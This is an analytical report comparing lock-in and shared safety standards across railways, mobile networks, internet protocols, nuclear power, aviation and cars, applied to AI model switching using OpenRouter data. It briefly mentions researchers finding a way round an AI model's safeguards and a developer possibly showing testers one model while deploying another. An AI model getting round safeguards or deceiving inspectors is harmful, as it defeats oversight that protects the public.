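|---|---|
| Zero | 100% |
| Half the baseline | 91% |
| Baseline | 79% |
| One and a half times the baseline | 47% |

These percentages describe the model, since nobody measured the baseline on a real railway. Puffert finds that, historically, common ownership did the most to bring about conversion. When the Pennsylvania Railroad leased three lines across Ohio in 1869, the costs and gains of converting them fell to one company. Sometimes a payment was enough, as when two American railways paid a large share of the cost of a third rail on the Canadian line between them. Governments can also pay each other to convert, but they rarely bring their railways under common ownership.

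### Mobile phones

Western Europe's first mobile networks were analogue and mostly incompatible, so a car phone from West Germany was useless in France. In 1987, operators from 13 European countries agreed to introduce one digital system, GSM, and a European directive reserved radio frequencies for it. The United States had a single analogue standard, but its regulator let operators choose their own digital ones. Some chose GSM, and others, including the company that became Verizon, chose CDMA. GSM gives each phone its own slices of time on a channel, while CDMA lets many phones transmit at once and separates them by code, so a phone built for one system could not use the other.

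The American approach had some merit because competition gave CDMA a chance to be proven in practice, and the GSM camp used code division in its own third-generation system. But that system was still incompatible with the American successor to CDMA, and by then both sides had spent heavily on networks.

The GSM and CDMA camps converged on a single standard, LTE, in the fourth generation. In 2007 Verizon announced that its next network would use LTE, which came from the organisation that maintained GSM. Vodafone, a GSM operator, owned 45 per cent of Verizon's mobile business at the time, so common ownership may have helped here too. Qualcomm, the company behind CDMA, abandoned its own rival to LTE in 2008.

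Verizon opened its LTE network in December 2010 and ran the CDMA network beside it until the end of 2022. For the first few years its phones contained both radios and used LTE for data and CDMA for calls. Neither camp had to adopt the other's old system or switch off a working network to agree. Operators paid for new equipment and customers for new phones, but they would have bought most of this anyway to get faster service, so it is hard to tell how much the convergence itself cost.

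A new generation of technology lets everyone choose standards again at a time when they are spending money anyway, and they can use that choice to converge or to split. When mobile phones moved from analogue to digital, Europe went from many standards to one, while America went from one to several.

The Chinese government backed a separate mobile standard, TD-SCDMA, to reduce the country's dependence on foreign technology and the royalties it paid. The state-owned company Datang developed the system with Siemens, and the International Telecommunication Union accepted it as one of several third-generation standards in 2000. China held back its third-generation licences until January 2009, in part to give TD-SCDMA time to mature. It assigned TD-SCDMA to China Mobile, the country's largest operator, and the foreign standards to China Mobile's two smaller competitors.

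By the end of 2013, China Mobile had about 190 million customers on its third-generation system, TD-SCDMA, but hardly anyone outside China used it. That December the government issued the first fourth-generation licences, for TD-LTE, a version of LTE that, like TD-SCDMA, sends and receives on the same frequency at different times. TD-LTE is part of the international LTE standard, and manufacturers could support both versions of LTE with one chip. China Mobile began closing its TD-SCDMA network around the end of the decade. TD-SCDMA had a huge captive market and the backing of a powerful state, but it lasted about ten years in commercial use. Its sponsors gave it up once they had a share in designing its replacement.

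5G also has a single worldwide standard, although in 2019 the United States restricted trade with Huawei, a main contributor to the standard. Those restrictions made American companies unsure whether they could legally sit on the same technical committees as Huawei, and in 2020 the US government changed its rules to let them. Rival governments can therefore split a supply chain and keep a shared standard, provided they let engineers from both sides keep working together on standards committees.

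### Internet protocols

On 1 January 1983 the ARPANET, the American military research network from which the internet grew, replaced its original protocol (a set of rules for exchanging data) with a new pair called TCP/IP. The network had only a few hundred computers, and the Defense Department, which paid for it, could order the change. Even so, some sites needed months to catch up.

TCP/IP soon had an official competitor. The International Organization for Standardization was developing a suite of protocols called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), and governments in Europe and North America expected it to win. From August 1990 the US government required federal agencies to ask for OSI when they bought new networks. But TCP/IP already worked, and universities could get it almost free with a popular version of the Unix operating system, while OSI products were late and expensive. Agencies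 could buy equipment that supported OSI and go on using TCP/IP. The government dropped the requirement in 1995.

A purchasing rule could get OSI installed but could not make people use it. Parts of OSI survived anyway, such as the format of the certificates that browsers use to check secure websites.

TCP/IP became very hard to change once it was the established standard. Version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4) allows about 4.3 billion addresses, too few for everyone's devices. In December 1995 engineers published a replacement, IPv6, with vastly more. A device that has only IPv4 can't communicate directly with one that has only IPv6, so a network that adopts IPv6 must also keep IPv4 while some of the sites its users want are still only on IPv4. Early adopters therefore pay to run both versions and get little in return.

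Engineers also found ways for many devices to share one IPv4 address. Gateways usually loosen lock-in, but this one removed much of the reason to move to IPv6. The central pool of IPv4 addresses ran out in February 2011, and the internet kept growing. In February 2024, with addresses scarce, Amazon's cloud service began charging half a cent an hour, or about $44 a year, for each public IPv4 address.

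According to Google, the share of its users who connect over IPv6 rose from below 1 per cent in mid-2012 to nearly half by 2025, thirty years after the first specification. Adoption is much higher in some countries, including India, where a large mobile operator built a new network in the 2010s and used IPv6 from the start.

IPv4 was hard to replace with IPv6 because it was a universal standard, even though no rival system or hostile government held IPv6 back. A worldwide AI safety standard could have the same problem. If its tests turned out to measure the wrong thing, each government might wait for the others before changing them. The agreement should therefore set a date for revising the tests.

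### What the reversals had in common

| Case | Who paid | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Southern US railways | The railways, which kept the gains | 11 months from decision to completion |
| Australian railways | Mostly governments | More than a century |
| Spanish and Portuguese railways | Nobody yet | Both governments have declined |
| Verizon's move from CDMA to LTE | Verizon and its customers, largely through normal upgrades | 12 years with both networks running |
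| IPv4 to IPv6 | Each network for itself | About half complete after 30 years |

People usually switched standards after the benefit of compatibility had grown. Southern railways converted once traffic with the North was large, whereas the Spanish ministry expects very little benefit from converting. Those who paid for the switch also tended to gain from it, or could make a deal with those who did. IPv6 doesn't fit this pattern, because when one network switches, much of the benefit goes to others.

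Britain's small coal wagons show that ownership can delay a change even when the gain would be large. Modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 per cent, according to research by Peter Scott summarised in *Path Dependence*. But collieries owned many of the old wagons, regulation protected those owners, and the railways would have saved little until most of the wagons had gone. The wagons were replaced only after the state nationalised the coal and rail industries in the 1940s. This is a fairly good candidate for the avoidable, lasting error that Liebowitz and Margolis thought rare, although Scott didn't work out whether changing the rules earlier would have been worth the cost.

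Timing also helped. Verizon adopted the common standard when it was due to buy a new network, and Spain did so when it was building new lines. The Erie's third rail and Verizon's two-radio phones also let people use both systems during the change, so they didn't all have to switch on the same day. The 1886 conversion had no such overlap, but it needed a cheap change and a small group of companies that already met regularly. The best time for the Malaysian ministry to adopt a new safety standard would probably be its next purchase of chips or software, with the old system running alongside for a while.

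These cases can't give a reliable success rate, because the sample favours dramatic reversals and dramatic failures. Historians write about the 1886 conversion because moving 13,000 miles of rail in two days was remarkable, and about Australia because the failure was so expensive. They write less about standards that companies agreed on before anyone was locked in, as the makers of compact discs did, or about differences too minor to be worth removing. A count of all the world's railways is less selective. By Puffert's figures, the most common gauge had nearly 60 per cent of the track in 2000, which is far from universal after 170 years, though many of the remaining breaks of gauge may never have been worth removing.

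These contests also differ from safety regulation in who benefits. A railway that matched its neighbour's gauge gained traffic for itself, while a country that accepts a costly safety test may mostly protect people elsewhere. Nuclear power, aviation and cars are closer comparisons in that respect.

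## Have rival technologies come under shared safety standards before?

If rival platforms always brought rival safety rules with them, countries with different reactors would have different nuclear safety duties, and countries with much the same cars would have much the same car rules. Roughly the opposite happened in both industries. Nuclear power, civil aviation and cars between them cover most of the possible combinations:

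| Case | Technology | Safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet and Western reactors before 1986 | Different | Separate |
| Soviet-designed and Western reactors since 1996 | Different | Shared general duties |
| Boeing and Airbus airliners | Competing designs that use the same airports | Shared minimum, with approvals that carry over |
| American and European cars | Very similar | Separate |

### Nuclear power

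Most nuclear power reactors use ordinary water, which engineers call light water, to carry away heat and slow the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. In the 1950s, designs based on heavy water, or on graphite and gas, were serious rivals. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributed light water's success to increasing returns, as in Arthur's model. The US Navy adopted light water early for its submarines and spent heavily on developing it, so the technology had a long head start when electricity companies began to buy reactors. American loans and fuel guarantees then helped sell it in Europe, and France gave up its own gas-cooled design in 1969. According to the trade journal NEI Magazine, gas-cooled reactors at first seemed likely to dominate, and light water was chosen largely because of factors outside the technology.

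Cowan's premise that light water reactors were inferior to their rivals is hard to check, because the rivals never got as much development. Britain kept building gas-cooled reactors, but its second generation ran years late and far over budget, so the world may have lost little by settling on light water. Still, the lock-in itself looks real. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that even severe accidents did not lead engineers to replace light water with a safer kind of reactor.

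The Soviet Union developed its reactors separately. One family, the VVER, used pressurised light water much as American reactors did. The other, the RBMK, used water as a coolant but graphite to slow the neutrons. This was dangerous because the chain reaction could speed up when the water turned to steam. RBMKs also lacked the strong containment building that surrounds most Western reactors. In April 1986 an RBMK at Chernobyl exploded and spread radioactive material over much of Europe.

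Within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl accident, governments had agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents and to help each other afterwards. They took longer to agree on common safety duties, and plant operators began cooperating on safety first. In May 1989 companies from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. WANO sends teams of engineers from some member companies to inspect the plants of others. The teams watch the staff at work for two or three weeks, then give the managers a confidential list of weaknesses. People speak more frankly when the findings are confidential, but the public can't tell whether the managers fix the weaknesses. Much of what the teams look for, such as whether maintenance workers report faults, matters in any kind of reactor.

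Governments adopted the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) at a conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It came into force in October 1996, and 95 states have ratified it, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Its obligations rest largely on general safety principles that the IAEA published in 1993. Each government must have safety laws and a regulator, ensure that plants have enough money and trained staff, and prepare for emergencies. Governments can meet these duties whichever coolant their reactors use.

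The treaty relies on peer review. Before each review meeting, normally every three years, a government submits a report on how it has carried out its obligations. Other governments read the report and send written questions, which its officials answer at the meeting. Nobody can fine a government for a bad report or shut down its reactors. The preamble, reproduced in Lexaris' *Convention on nuclear safety*, uses the term "incentive Convention", and the main incentive is to avoid embarrassment in front of other countries' regulators.

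The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* makes some allowance for older reactors. Under Article 6, a government must take appropriate steps to review its existing plants, make all reasonably practicable improvements, and plan to close any plant that it can't upgrade. But it may consider its energy supply and the social and economic effects when it sets the closing date, so a country that depended on RBMKs could join without shutting them down. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have held existing plants to stricter goals. The United States and other countries opposed it, and in 2015 governments settled for a declaration with no legal force. This gives some support to the lock-in argument, because governments with very different reactors could all accept general duties but could not agree on a binding rule that might have required expensive changes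 to existing plants.

The European Union could offer more than approval from fellow regulators. It made closing eight Soviet-designed reactors a condition of membership for Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria, and it helped pay for the closures. Lithuania's two were RBMKs that supplied most of its electricity, and it shut the second at the end of 2009. The other six were an early type of VVER. The EU let later VVERs keep running in Slovakia, Bulgaria, Hungary and the Czech Republic, so it objected to particular designs, not to Soviet technology in general. Russia wasn't joining the EU and still runs several RBMKs, but it modified them to shut down faster and to gain less power when their cooling water turns to steam.

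Countries that bought foreign reactors have also applied their own safety rules to them. When Finland bought two VVER reactors from the Soviet Union in the 1970s, it insisted on a Western type of containment and Western control systems to satisfy its own regulator. China has reactors of American, French, Canadian and Russian design, and one Chinese regulator oversees them all.

### Civil aviation

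Air travel crosses borders, so governments set up common rules early. The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that now has 193 member states. ICAO sets minimum standards for aircraft, pilots, airports and air traffic control. Each member must recognise the airworthiness certificates that other members issue to their own aircraft, if the certificates meet ICAO's minimum standards.

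ICAO can't force a government to apply a standard. A government whose practice differs from a standard must notify ICAO, which tells the other members. Some governments fail to give notice, but the procedure still lets a country stay in the system without applying every standard, and it shows the other members where the exceptions are.

The aviation authority in a manufacturer's home country approves a new aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. To sell the aircraft abroad, the manufacturer also needs the buyer's authority to validate that certificate. Where the two authorities have an agreement, as those of the United States and the EU do, the buyer's authority relies on most of the home authority's work and concentrates on new features and on points where its own rules differ. Boeing and Airbus cockpits are different enough that pilots need separate qualifications to fly them, yet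 the US and European authorities approve both makes.

Validation depends on trust, and two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX damaged it. The crashes killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019. In both, flight-control software reacted to a false reading from a single sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had validated the result. China grounded the aircraft first, the EU followed a day later, and the United States a day after that. They also lifted their bans separately:

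- The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020.
- EASA did so in January 2021, after its own review and with some extra conditions.
- Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023.

Since the crashes, EASA has checked Boeing's designs more closely itself. It had good reason to, because when one authority misses a fault, every authority that relies on its certificate misses it too. The same would be true of AI tests. Approvals became slower and more expensive, but the United States and the EU kept their agreement and no country left ICAO.

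The C919, a Chinese passenger jet, is a harder test because its maker and its examiners come from rival powers. State-owned Comac built it to compete with the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737. China's authority certified it in 2022, and Comac had delivered 37 to Chinese airlines by July 2026. EASA's test pilots flew it in Shanghai, deliberately stalling and spinning it, and found "no major hardware risks", according to two sources cited in *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* (Chen, 2026). But flight tests are part of the third of EASA's four steps, and the sources cautioned that certification was not imminent. In November, *Beyond Western Validation* (Wu, 2026), an analysis from the consultancy Tianlux, still called Western validation "a multi-year process".

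Chinese airlines can fly the C919 abroad under Chinese airworthiness certificates, and Air China has flown it daily to Ulaanbaatar since August. A foreign airline that wants to register a C919 at home needs its own authority's approval, and so far foreign airlines have introduced only Comac's smaller C909. China is seeking these approvals one country at a time. Indonesia required evacuation demonstrations and 100 hours of proving flights before it let an airline operate the C909. On 9 November, Thailand signed a memorandum on accepting products that China's authority has approved. Wu notes that each national authority still makes the final decision.

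These deals could lead to a separate network of approvals centred on China. But the prospect of foreign sales also gives Comac a reason to satisfy Western regulators. *China's C919 on Malaysia Airlines' radar, but Western certification preferred* (Chen, 2026) reports that an executive at Malaysia Aviation Group, which owns Malaysia Airlines, said Western certification would increase the C919's opportunities. A possible buyer in a third country is therefore encouraging a Chinese supplier to pass European tests. If the bundling argument held, we would expect the buyer to adopt the supplier's rules along with the product.

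Governments can also use approvals as bargaining chips. Airbus deliveries to China ran late in 2026, reportedly because Europe was slow to approve the C919 (NBR, *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval*, 2026). Deliveries to China picked up in May, when Airbus delivered 81 aircraft worldwide, 30 more than a year earlier (aero.de, citing Reuters, *Airbus kann im Mai viele Flugzeuge nach China liefern*, 2026). If the reports are right, a trade dispute caused the delay rather than incompatible technology, since Chinese airlines already fly large numbers of Airbus aircraft.

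### Cars

The same companies sell many of the same models in America and Europe, but the two have kept separate safety regimes for more than half a century.

Under a 1958 UN agreement, a government authority approves a type of vehicle or part before it goes on sale. Other countries that apply the same UN regulation must accept the approval without repeating the tests. The EU, Japan, South Korea and Malaysia all take part. The United States doesn't, because its carmakers certify their own cars. The US regulator writes the standards, buys some cars from dealers to test, and can order a recall if they fail. It doesn't approve cars before sale, so other governments have no US approval to recognise.

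The tests also differ. Some American crash tests use dummies without seat belts, while European rules do more to protect pedestrians. A manufacturer can usually satisfy both sets of rules by testing twice and changing some parts.

In 1998 governments created a second agreement that suits both systems, and the United States, the EU, Japan and China all belong to it. Its members adopt global technical regulations by consensus, and each country can enforce them through approvals or self-certification. A member that votes for a regulation must begin the process of putting it into national law, but doesn't have to end up with the same rule, and no member has to accept another's tests. In a quarter of a century the members have adopted only about two dozen regulations. The United States supported the 2008 regulation on pedestrian protection but didn't propose a matching rule until September 2024.

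The EU and the United States tried to go further in the talks on a Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership, which ran from 2013 to 2016. Carmakers wanted each side to accept cars built to the other's standards, arguing that they were about equally safe. In 2015 Carol Flannagan and colleagues, in research commissioned by the industry, found that European-standard cars protected people better in frontal and side crashes, while American-standard cars did better in rollovers. Regulators who insist that every requirement be equivalent will therefore recognise very little of each other's standards. If they compare only the overall result, they may give up a protection that matters on their own roads. The trade talks stopped after the American election of 2016, for reasons that went well beyond cars.

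The idea came back in August 2025, when the United States and the EU wrote that for cars they "intend to accept and provide mutual recognition to each other's standards" (European Commission, *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework on an agreement*, 2025). The European Transport Safety Council objected the same day that the EU was putting trade ahead of lives (*Mutual recognition deal with U.S. will cost lives on Europe's roads*, 2025). In December, American carmakers complained that a planned change to EU rules would keep out their largest pickup trucks and contradict the deal. A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU had committed only to "work towards" recognition, which the two sides had not yet agreed on, according to WardsAuto.

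Tariff changes have moved faster than safety rules. The European Parliament gave final approval to the tariff laws from the same deal in June 2026, according to its *EU-US trade* (2026). In November its committees backed new safety requirements for cars, including a system to detect a child inside, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* (2026). If those requirements become law and the United States doesn't copy them, EU and US car safety rules will differ more than they did when the two sides promised to recognise each other's rules.

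Authorities can disagree even about the same car under the same law. The Dutch vehicle authority provisionally approved Tesla's FSD Supervised, software that drives the car while a human watches. The Czech Republic recognised the approval in September 2026 (Vimal, 2026, *Czech Republic grants provisional approval to Tesla's FSD system*). Three months earlier, Sweden's transport authority had urged the EU to reject the software unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits (Vimal, 2026, *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software*). The Swedish objection is about what the software should be allowed to do, so giving every country the same platform wouldn't resolve it.

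### What brought the rules together

Countries with different reactor technologies have accepted the same nuclear safety duties, including those with RBMKs, VVERs, heavy-water reactors and gas-cooled reactors. A common technology hasn't guaranteed common standards either, since American and European cars work in much the same way but follow different safety rules. Both cases weaken the bundling step in the argument about AI, which assumes that a country's choice of chips or models will determine its safety rules. Anyone who accepts that step needs to explain why AI should differ from reactors and cars.

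Exposure to other countries' mistakes seems to explain the pattern better. Fallout and airliners cross borders, so every government has a reason to care how carefully the others regulate both industries. An unsafe American car mostly endangers Americans unless it is exported. The 1958 agreement also fits this explanation, because it began in Europe, where people often drive between countries. Three industries are too few to prove the explanation, but if it is right, governments have a stronger motive to agree on standards for AI that could help someone attack foreign computer networks than for a chatbot that gives bad advice at home.

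Agreement also depends on how specific a standard is. Governments accepted duties to have a nuclear regulator and train staff, whatever reactors they ran, but disagreed about stricter goals for existing plants. When the EU enforced a demanding standard on its new members, eight reactors could not meet it at an acceptable cost. A shared AI standard that required particular chip features could face the same problem, so the lock-in argument deserves more weight for such a standard than for a duty to report accidents.

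### Are these industries too different from AI?

Accidents that nobody could ignore largely explain the agreement on nuclear safety, but not the one on aviation. It is hard to imagine Soviet plants inviting Western inspection teams in 1985, the year before Chernobyl. Even after the accident, governments took eight years to agree on a safety convention, and it came into force two years later. Governments set up ICAO to make international air travel workable, without waiting for a particular disaster. Accidents also don't always lead to shared standards. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide, yet Europe and America still have separate rules. Those deaths come a few at a time, and people usually blame a driver. If harm from AI is similarly scattered and people blame the users, it may do little to bring governments together.

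AI also changes much faster. A reactor can run for more than 40 years, while developers replace their leading models within months. An AI model that had to wait as long for foreign approval as the C919 has would be obsolete before it was approved. This is a good argument against approving each model the way regulators approve airliners, but a weaker one against duties that apply to the developer. The nuclear treaty has kept the same basic duties for three decades while reactor designs changed. Fast replacement may also loosen lock-in, as new generations of mobile networks did.

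A more serious difference is that AI models are harder to inspect than aircraft. Pilots can push an aircraft to its limits, and engineers understand the physics well enough to predict how it will behave in untested conditions. Testers of an AI model can't do this nearly as well, and a developer could show them one model and use another. Having a physical object to examine is no guarantee, though, since the 737 MAX passed its inspections with a fatal flaw in its software. AI is also easier to inspect in one way, because a developer can give copies of a model to two authorities to test at the same time, for far less than a campaign of test flights costs. Poor inspection would make any shared standard less reliable, but the problem is much the same for American and Chinese models and doesn't come from incompatible platforms.

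Military use may be a bigger obstacle than any of these. The nuclear treaty covers only civilian power plants on land, and the Chicago Convention leaves out military aircraft, so governments could accept common rules without opening their submarines and bombers to foreign inspectors. That line is harder to draw for AI, because the same model can write accounting software and look for weaknesses in an enemy's computers. Governments would face that difficulty even if they all used the same chips.

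## How hard is it to switch from one AI model to another?

A programmer who reaches AI models through OpenRouter, an online marketplace, can switch models by changing a single piece of text. OpenRouter resells access to models from almost every major developer, at the developer's price plus a small fee. It also publishes each model's usage in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. These figures are probably the best public record of what customers do when switching takes almost no effort. They are much less informative about customers with contracts, old data and rules to follow, such as the Malaysian ministry.

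### How long a version keeps its customers

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used OpenRouter's figures to measure how quickly a model loses its place in the market. They rebuilt the weekly record from 437 archived copies of the site's rankings, plus its official data for recent weeks. The data cover 358 versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. A version is one fixed set of trained parameters, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It doesn't wear out, so if customers spend a smaller share of their money on it, it is nearly always because something else has become more attractive.

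The study focuses mainly on 62 frontier versions, which ranked in the top tenth for capability when they were released. Because customers take a few weeks to adopt a new model, it measures each version's decline from the fourth week. The median frontier version lost half its share of OpenRouter's revenue in the next twelve weeks, three quarters in twenty weeks, and about 96 per cent in a year.

A regression on the same 62 versions gives a slightly shorter half-life. It puts the average decline at 0.070 log points a week, which means that a version keeps about 93 per cent of its share from one week to the next:

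share after t weeks = starting share × e^(−0.070 × t)

At a steady rate of 0.070 per week, the share halves in 9.9 weeks (ln 2 ÷ 0.070). This differs from the twelve-week half-life because the regression fits one rate to the whole first year, while twelve weeks is how long the median version takes to reach the halfway mark. After twelve weeks, 43 per cent of the share would remain at the steady rate, but the median version still has 50 per cent. Both are at 25 per cent after twenty weeks, so the median version falls more slowly at first and then catches up.

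Newer models from rival developers took about four fifths of the lost share. This estimate falls to about two thirds under a different definition of the frontier, but rivals remain the main cause of the loss. The developer's own newer models took between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily customers swap one of its models for another. Price cuts explained almost none of the loss.

A model version's share of spending can fall even if no customer leaves it. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, and the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8 per cent less than it had near the start. Old customers could have stayed where they were while new spending went to new models. Zhang and colleagues partly address this possibility by looking inside 277 applications that buy models through OpenRouter. Versions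 also lost share within these applications, and the applications that relied on older versions grew slightly faster than the rest. A new frontier version typically became one of an application's ten most-used models a week after it reached the marketplace.

But applications also grow, and an application could keep its old tasks on an old model while giving new tasks to a new one. The evidence is therefore stronger for new work than for old. New work is the better test of lock-in in Arthur's sense, and on OpenRouter new spending goes to the newcomer.

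### Programmers and translators

Versions lose their place much faster in some uses than in others:

| Use | Share of classified tokens | Weeks for a frontier version's share to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 |
| Technology | 22% | 14 |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 |
| Legal | 0.9% | 22 |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 |
| Health | 0.8% | 38 |
| Translation | 0.9% | No decline |

Zhang and colleagues explain most of these differences with a simple formula:

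yearly decline in log points = θ × (1 − s) × g

Here θ is how strongly customers respond to a more capable model, s is the version's own share, and g is how fast the models on offer improve. For programming, θ is about 3.0 and g is 1.04, so a version with a small share should lose about 3 log points a year, or 0.06 a week. The measured rate is higher, at 0.081 a week. For legal work θ is only 1.5, and the formula gives about 0.03 a week, which matches the measured rate. The difference in θ is plausible because a coding agent with a weak model produces programs that don't run, while a slightly weaker summary of a contract may still be useful.

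The formula fails for translation, where it predicts a decline of 0.032 a week but the average change over a version's first year is zero. Translators take up new versions gradually, so that average combines a long rise with a later fall. They also keep old versions longer than programmers do. In 2026, versions more than a year old handled 12 per cent of translation tokens, compared with 0.2 per cent of programming tokens.

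This could be lock-in, but some users, such as a ministry translating Malay forms into English, may keep an old model because it works well enough. Still, the headline half-life comes mostly from programmers, and a ministry probably does more translation and legal work than a typical OpenRouter customer.

### Loyalty to a developer

Customers who stop using a model can stay with the company that made it. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the American developer Anthropic, accounted for more than 80 per cent of OpenRouter's paid revenue. It lost three quarters of that share within four weeks after Anthropic released its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

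*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examines the release of Claude 3.7 more closely, using daily OpenRouter data from January to April 2025. Use of Claude 3.5 fell as Claude 3.7 arrived, but use of competing models such as DeepSeek and GPT-4o didn't visibly change. Claude 3.7 also kept more traffic than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it cost $3 per million tokens against Gemini's $1.25 and scored 60 per cent on a programming benchmark against Gemini's 73. The comparison is imperfect because Gemini 2.5 Pro was new and at first rationed. Fradkin couldn't tell whether customers stayed because of the brand, because their coding tools worked best with Claude, or because Claude was better in ways that the benchmark missed, which would not be lock-in.

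Zhang and colleagues found that Anthropic earned more on OpenRouter than any other developer in 106 of 116 weeks. But it kept releasing new models in that period, accounting for 8 of the 30 frontier versions that entered the market. Under the researchers' demand model, a leading developer that stopped releasing models would lose about 87 per cent of its share in a year. This prediction is untested because no leading developer has stopped.

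Many customers also use models from several developers at once. Fradkin found a mix of models in all four popular applications he examined, two for coding and two for chat. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each application has thousands of users and each of them might use only one model.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users of AI chat assistants about which ones they had used in the past six months. Of the 170 who gave complete answers, 82.4 per cent named two or more and 52.9 per cent named three or more. The researchers conclude that switching costs are negligible. That goes a bit far, since someone who tried a second assistant once in six months counts as using two. They also recruited mostly through technology forums and professional networks in late 2025, and nearly four fifths of the respondents used AI daily, so the general public probably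 tries fewer assistants.

Content filtering was among the most common complaints in the answers, and users of Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's xAI, often chose it for its content policy. If people can easily leave a strict model, its developer can lose users by being strict. Easy switching therefore makes it easier for developers to adopt a shared safety standard, but gives a developer more to lose by adopting one alone.

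### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026 a US government order unintentionally tested how hard it is to switch AI models. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person", according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

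Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The company trained a new filter that blocks their technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stops harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Lutnick confirmed this publicly, according to Bove's (2026) *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 returned the next day, but Mythos 5 at first returned only to a set of American organisations.

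Customers lost access to a leading model with only a few hours' notice. The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* used OpenRouter's daily data to work out where they went. Anthropic's share of tokens fell from 20.7 per cent in the week of 9 June to 17.6 per cent in the week of 23 June. GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from zero to 6.7 per cent. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 on 16 June as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

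These shares need some correction. GLM didn't start at zero. The post's daily figures show that an older version, GLM-5.1, handled about 380 billion tokens in the week of 9 June, which would be about 1.3 per cent of the total. The percentages for the two weeks are also based on different totals. Seven suppliers add up to 100 per cent in the week of 9 June, which leaves nothing for GLM-5.1 or hundreds of smaller models, but the same seven add up to 88.5 per cent two weeks later. Among these seven alone, Anthropic's share went from 20.7 to 19.9 per cent, and it had been 19.1 per cent in the week before Fable 5 came out. So GLM gained a lot, but it took share from nearly every supplier, and Anthropic did little worse than the other established ones.

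The totals are uncertain too. Sacra's investor research note *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* puts Z.ai at about 570 billion tokens a day with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek at 3 trillion, while the blog puts them at about 330 billion and 1 trillion. Both show GLM growing quickly, but a change of a point or two in any company's share could be due to how the tokens were counted.

This would be a weak test of lock-in even with perfect figures. Fable 5 disappeared three days after its release, so hardly anyone had built much on it. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers could return to the one they had used the week before. GLM-5.2 came out four days after Fable 5 disappeared, at about a tenth of its price, and would have won customers anyway. A better test would be the sudden loss of every model from one developer after its customers had relied on them for a year.

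Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June but has since recovered, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*, a press report reposted on the LINK mailing list. The recovery could mean either that customers are loyal or that Anthropic has other good models to sell.

### Contracts, testing and memory

OpenRouter attracts customers who want to be able to switch. Its figures exclude large companies that negotiate contracts directly with a developer and people who use a developer's own app. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies to switch more slowly, but didn't measure this.

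The best evidence on companies comes from a mid-2025 survey of 150 technical leaders by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. According to Awan and colleagues, the survey found that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI among business customers and that most organisations used several models at once. Menlo also reported that only 11 per cent had changed supplier in the past year, while 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from their existing supplier. The market leader can therefore change even when few customers switch, because new spending goes to the newly preferred supplier.

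More recent spending data also show businesses switching quickly between models from the same developer. In late July 2026, Anthropic launched Opus 5, a smaller and cheaper model than its Fable 5. Businesses were soon spending more on Opus 5 than on Fable 5, according to figures from the payments company Ramp cited in the report on the LINK mailing list.

Investors seem to think that some AI suppliers would lose customers more easily than others. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) compares share prices around two Chinese model releases. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, shares in Zhipu AI, which makes GLM, fell 35 per cent and shares in MiniMax fell 17 per cent. Alibaba and Tencent, which also make models but sell them alongside cloud services and many other products, lost about 1 per cent. Taboga argues that bundled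 products, switching costs and trust protect the larger companies, but treats the pattern as suggestive only because other news also moved markets that week.

Much of the cost of switching is testing. A company has to check a new model on its own work and adapt its software before it can rely on the results. Even on OpenRouter, customers take about five and a half weeks to make half of their eventual adjustment to a new release. Small customers also take longer to recover the cost. Suppose that testing costs $50,000 and the new model would cut a customer's bill by a fifth. A company that spends $1 million a month would recover the cost in about eight days. A small agency that spends $2,000 a month would need more than ten years, so it makes sense for the agency not to switch.

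Switching models can mean accepting different contract terms. Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse, and acknowledged that this harmed its relations with customers. A ministry with strict rules on government data might need months of legal review to accept such a condition, even if the software worked on the first day.

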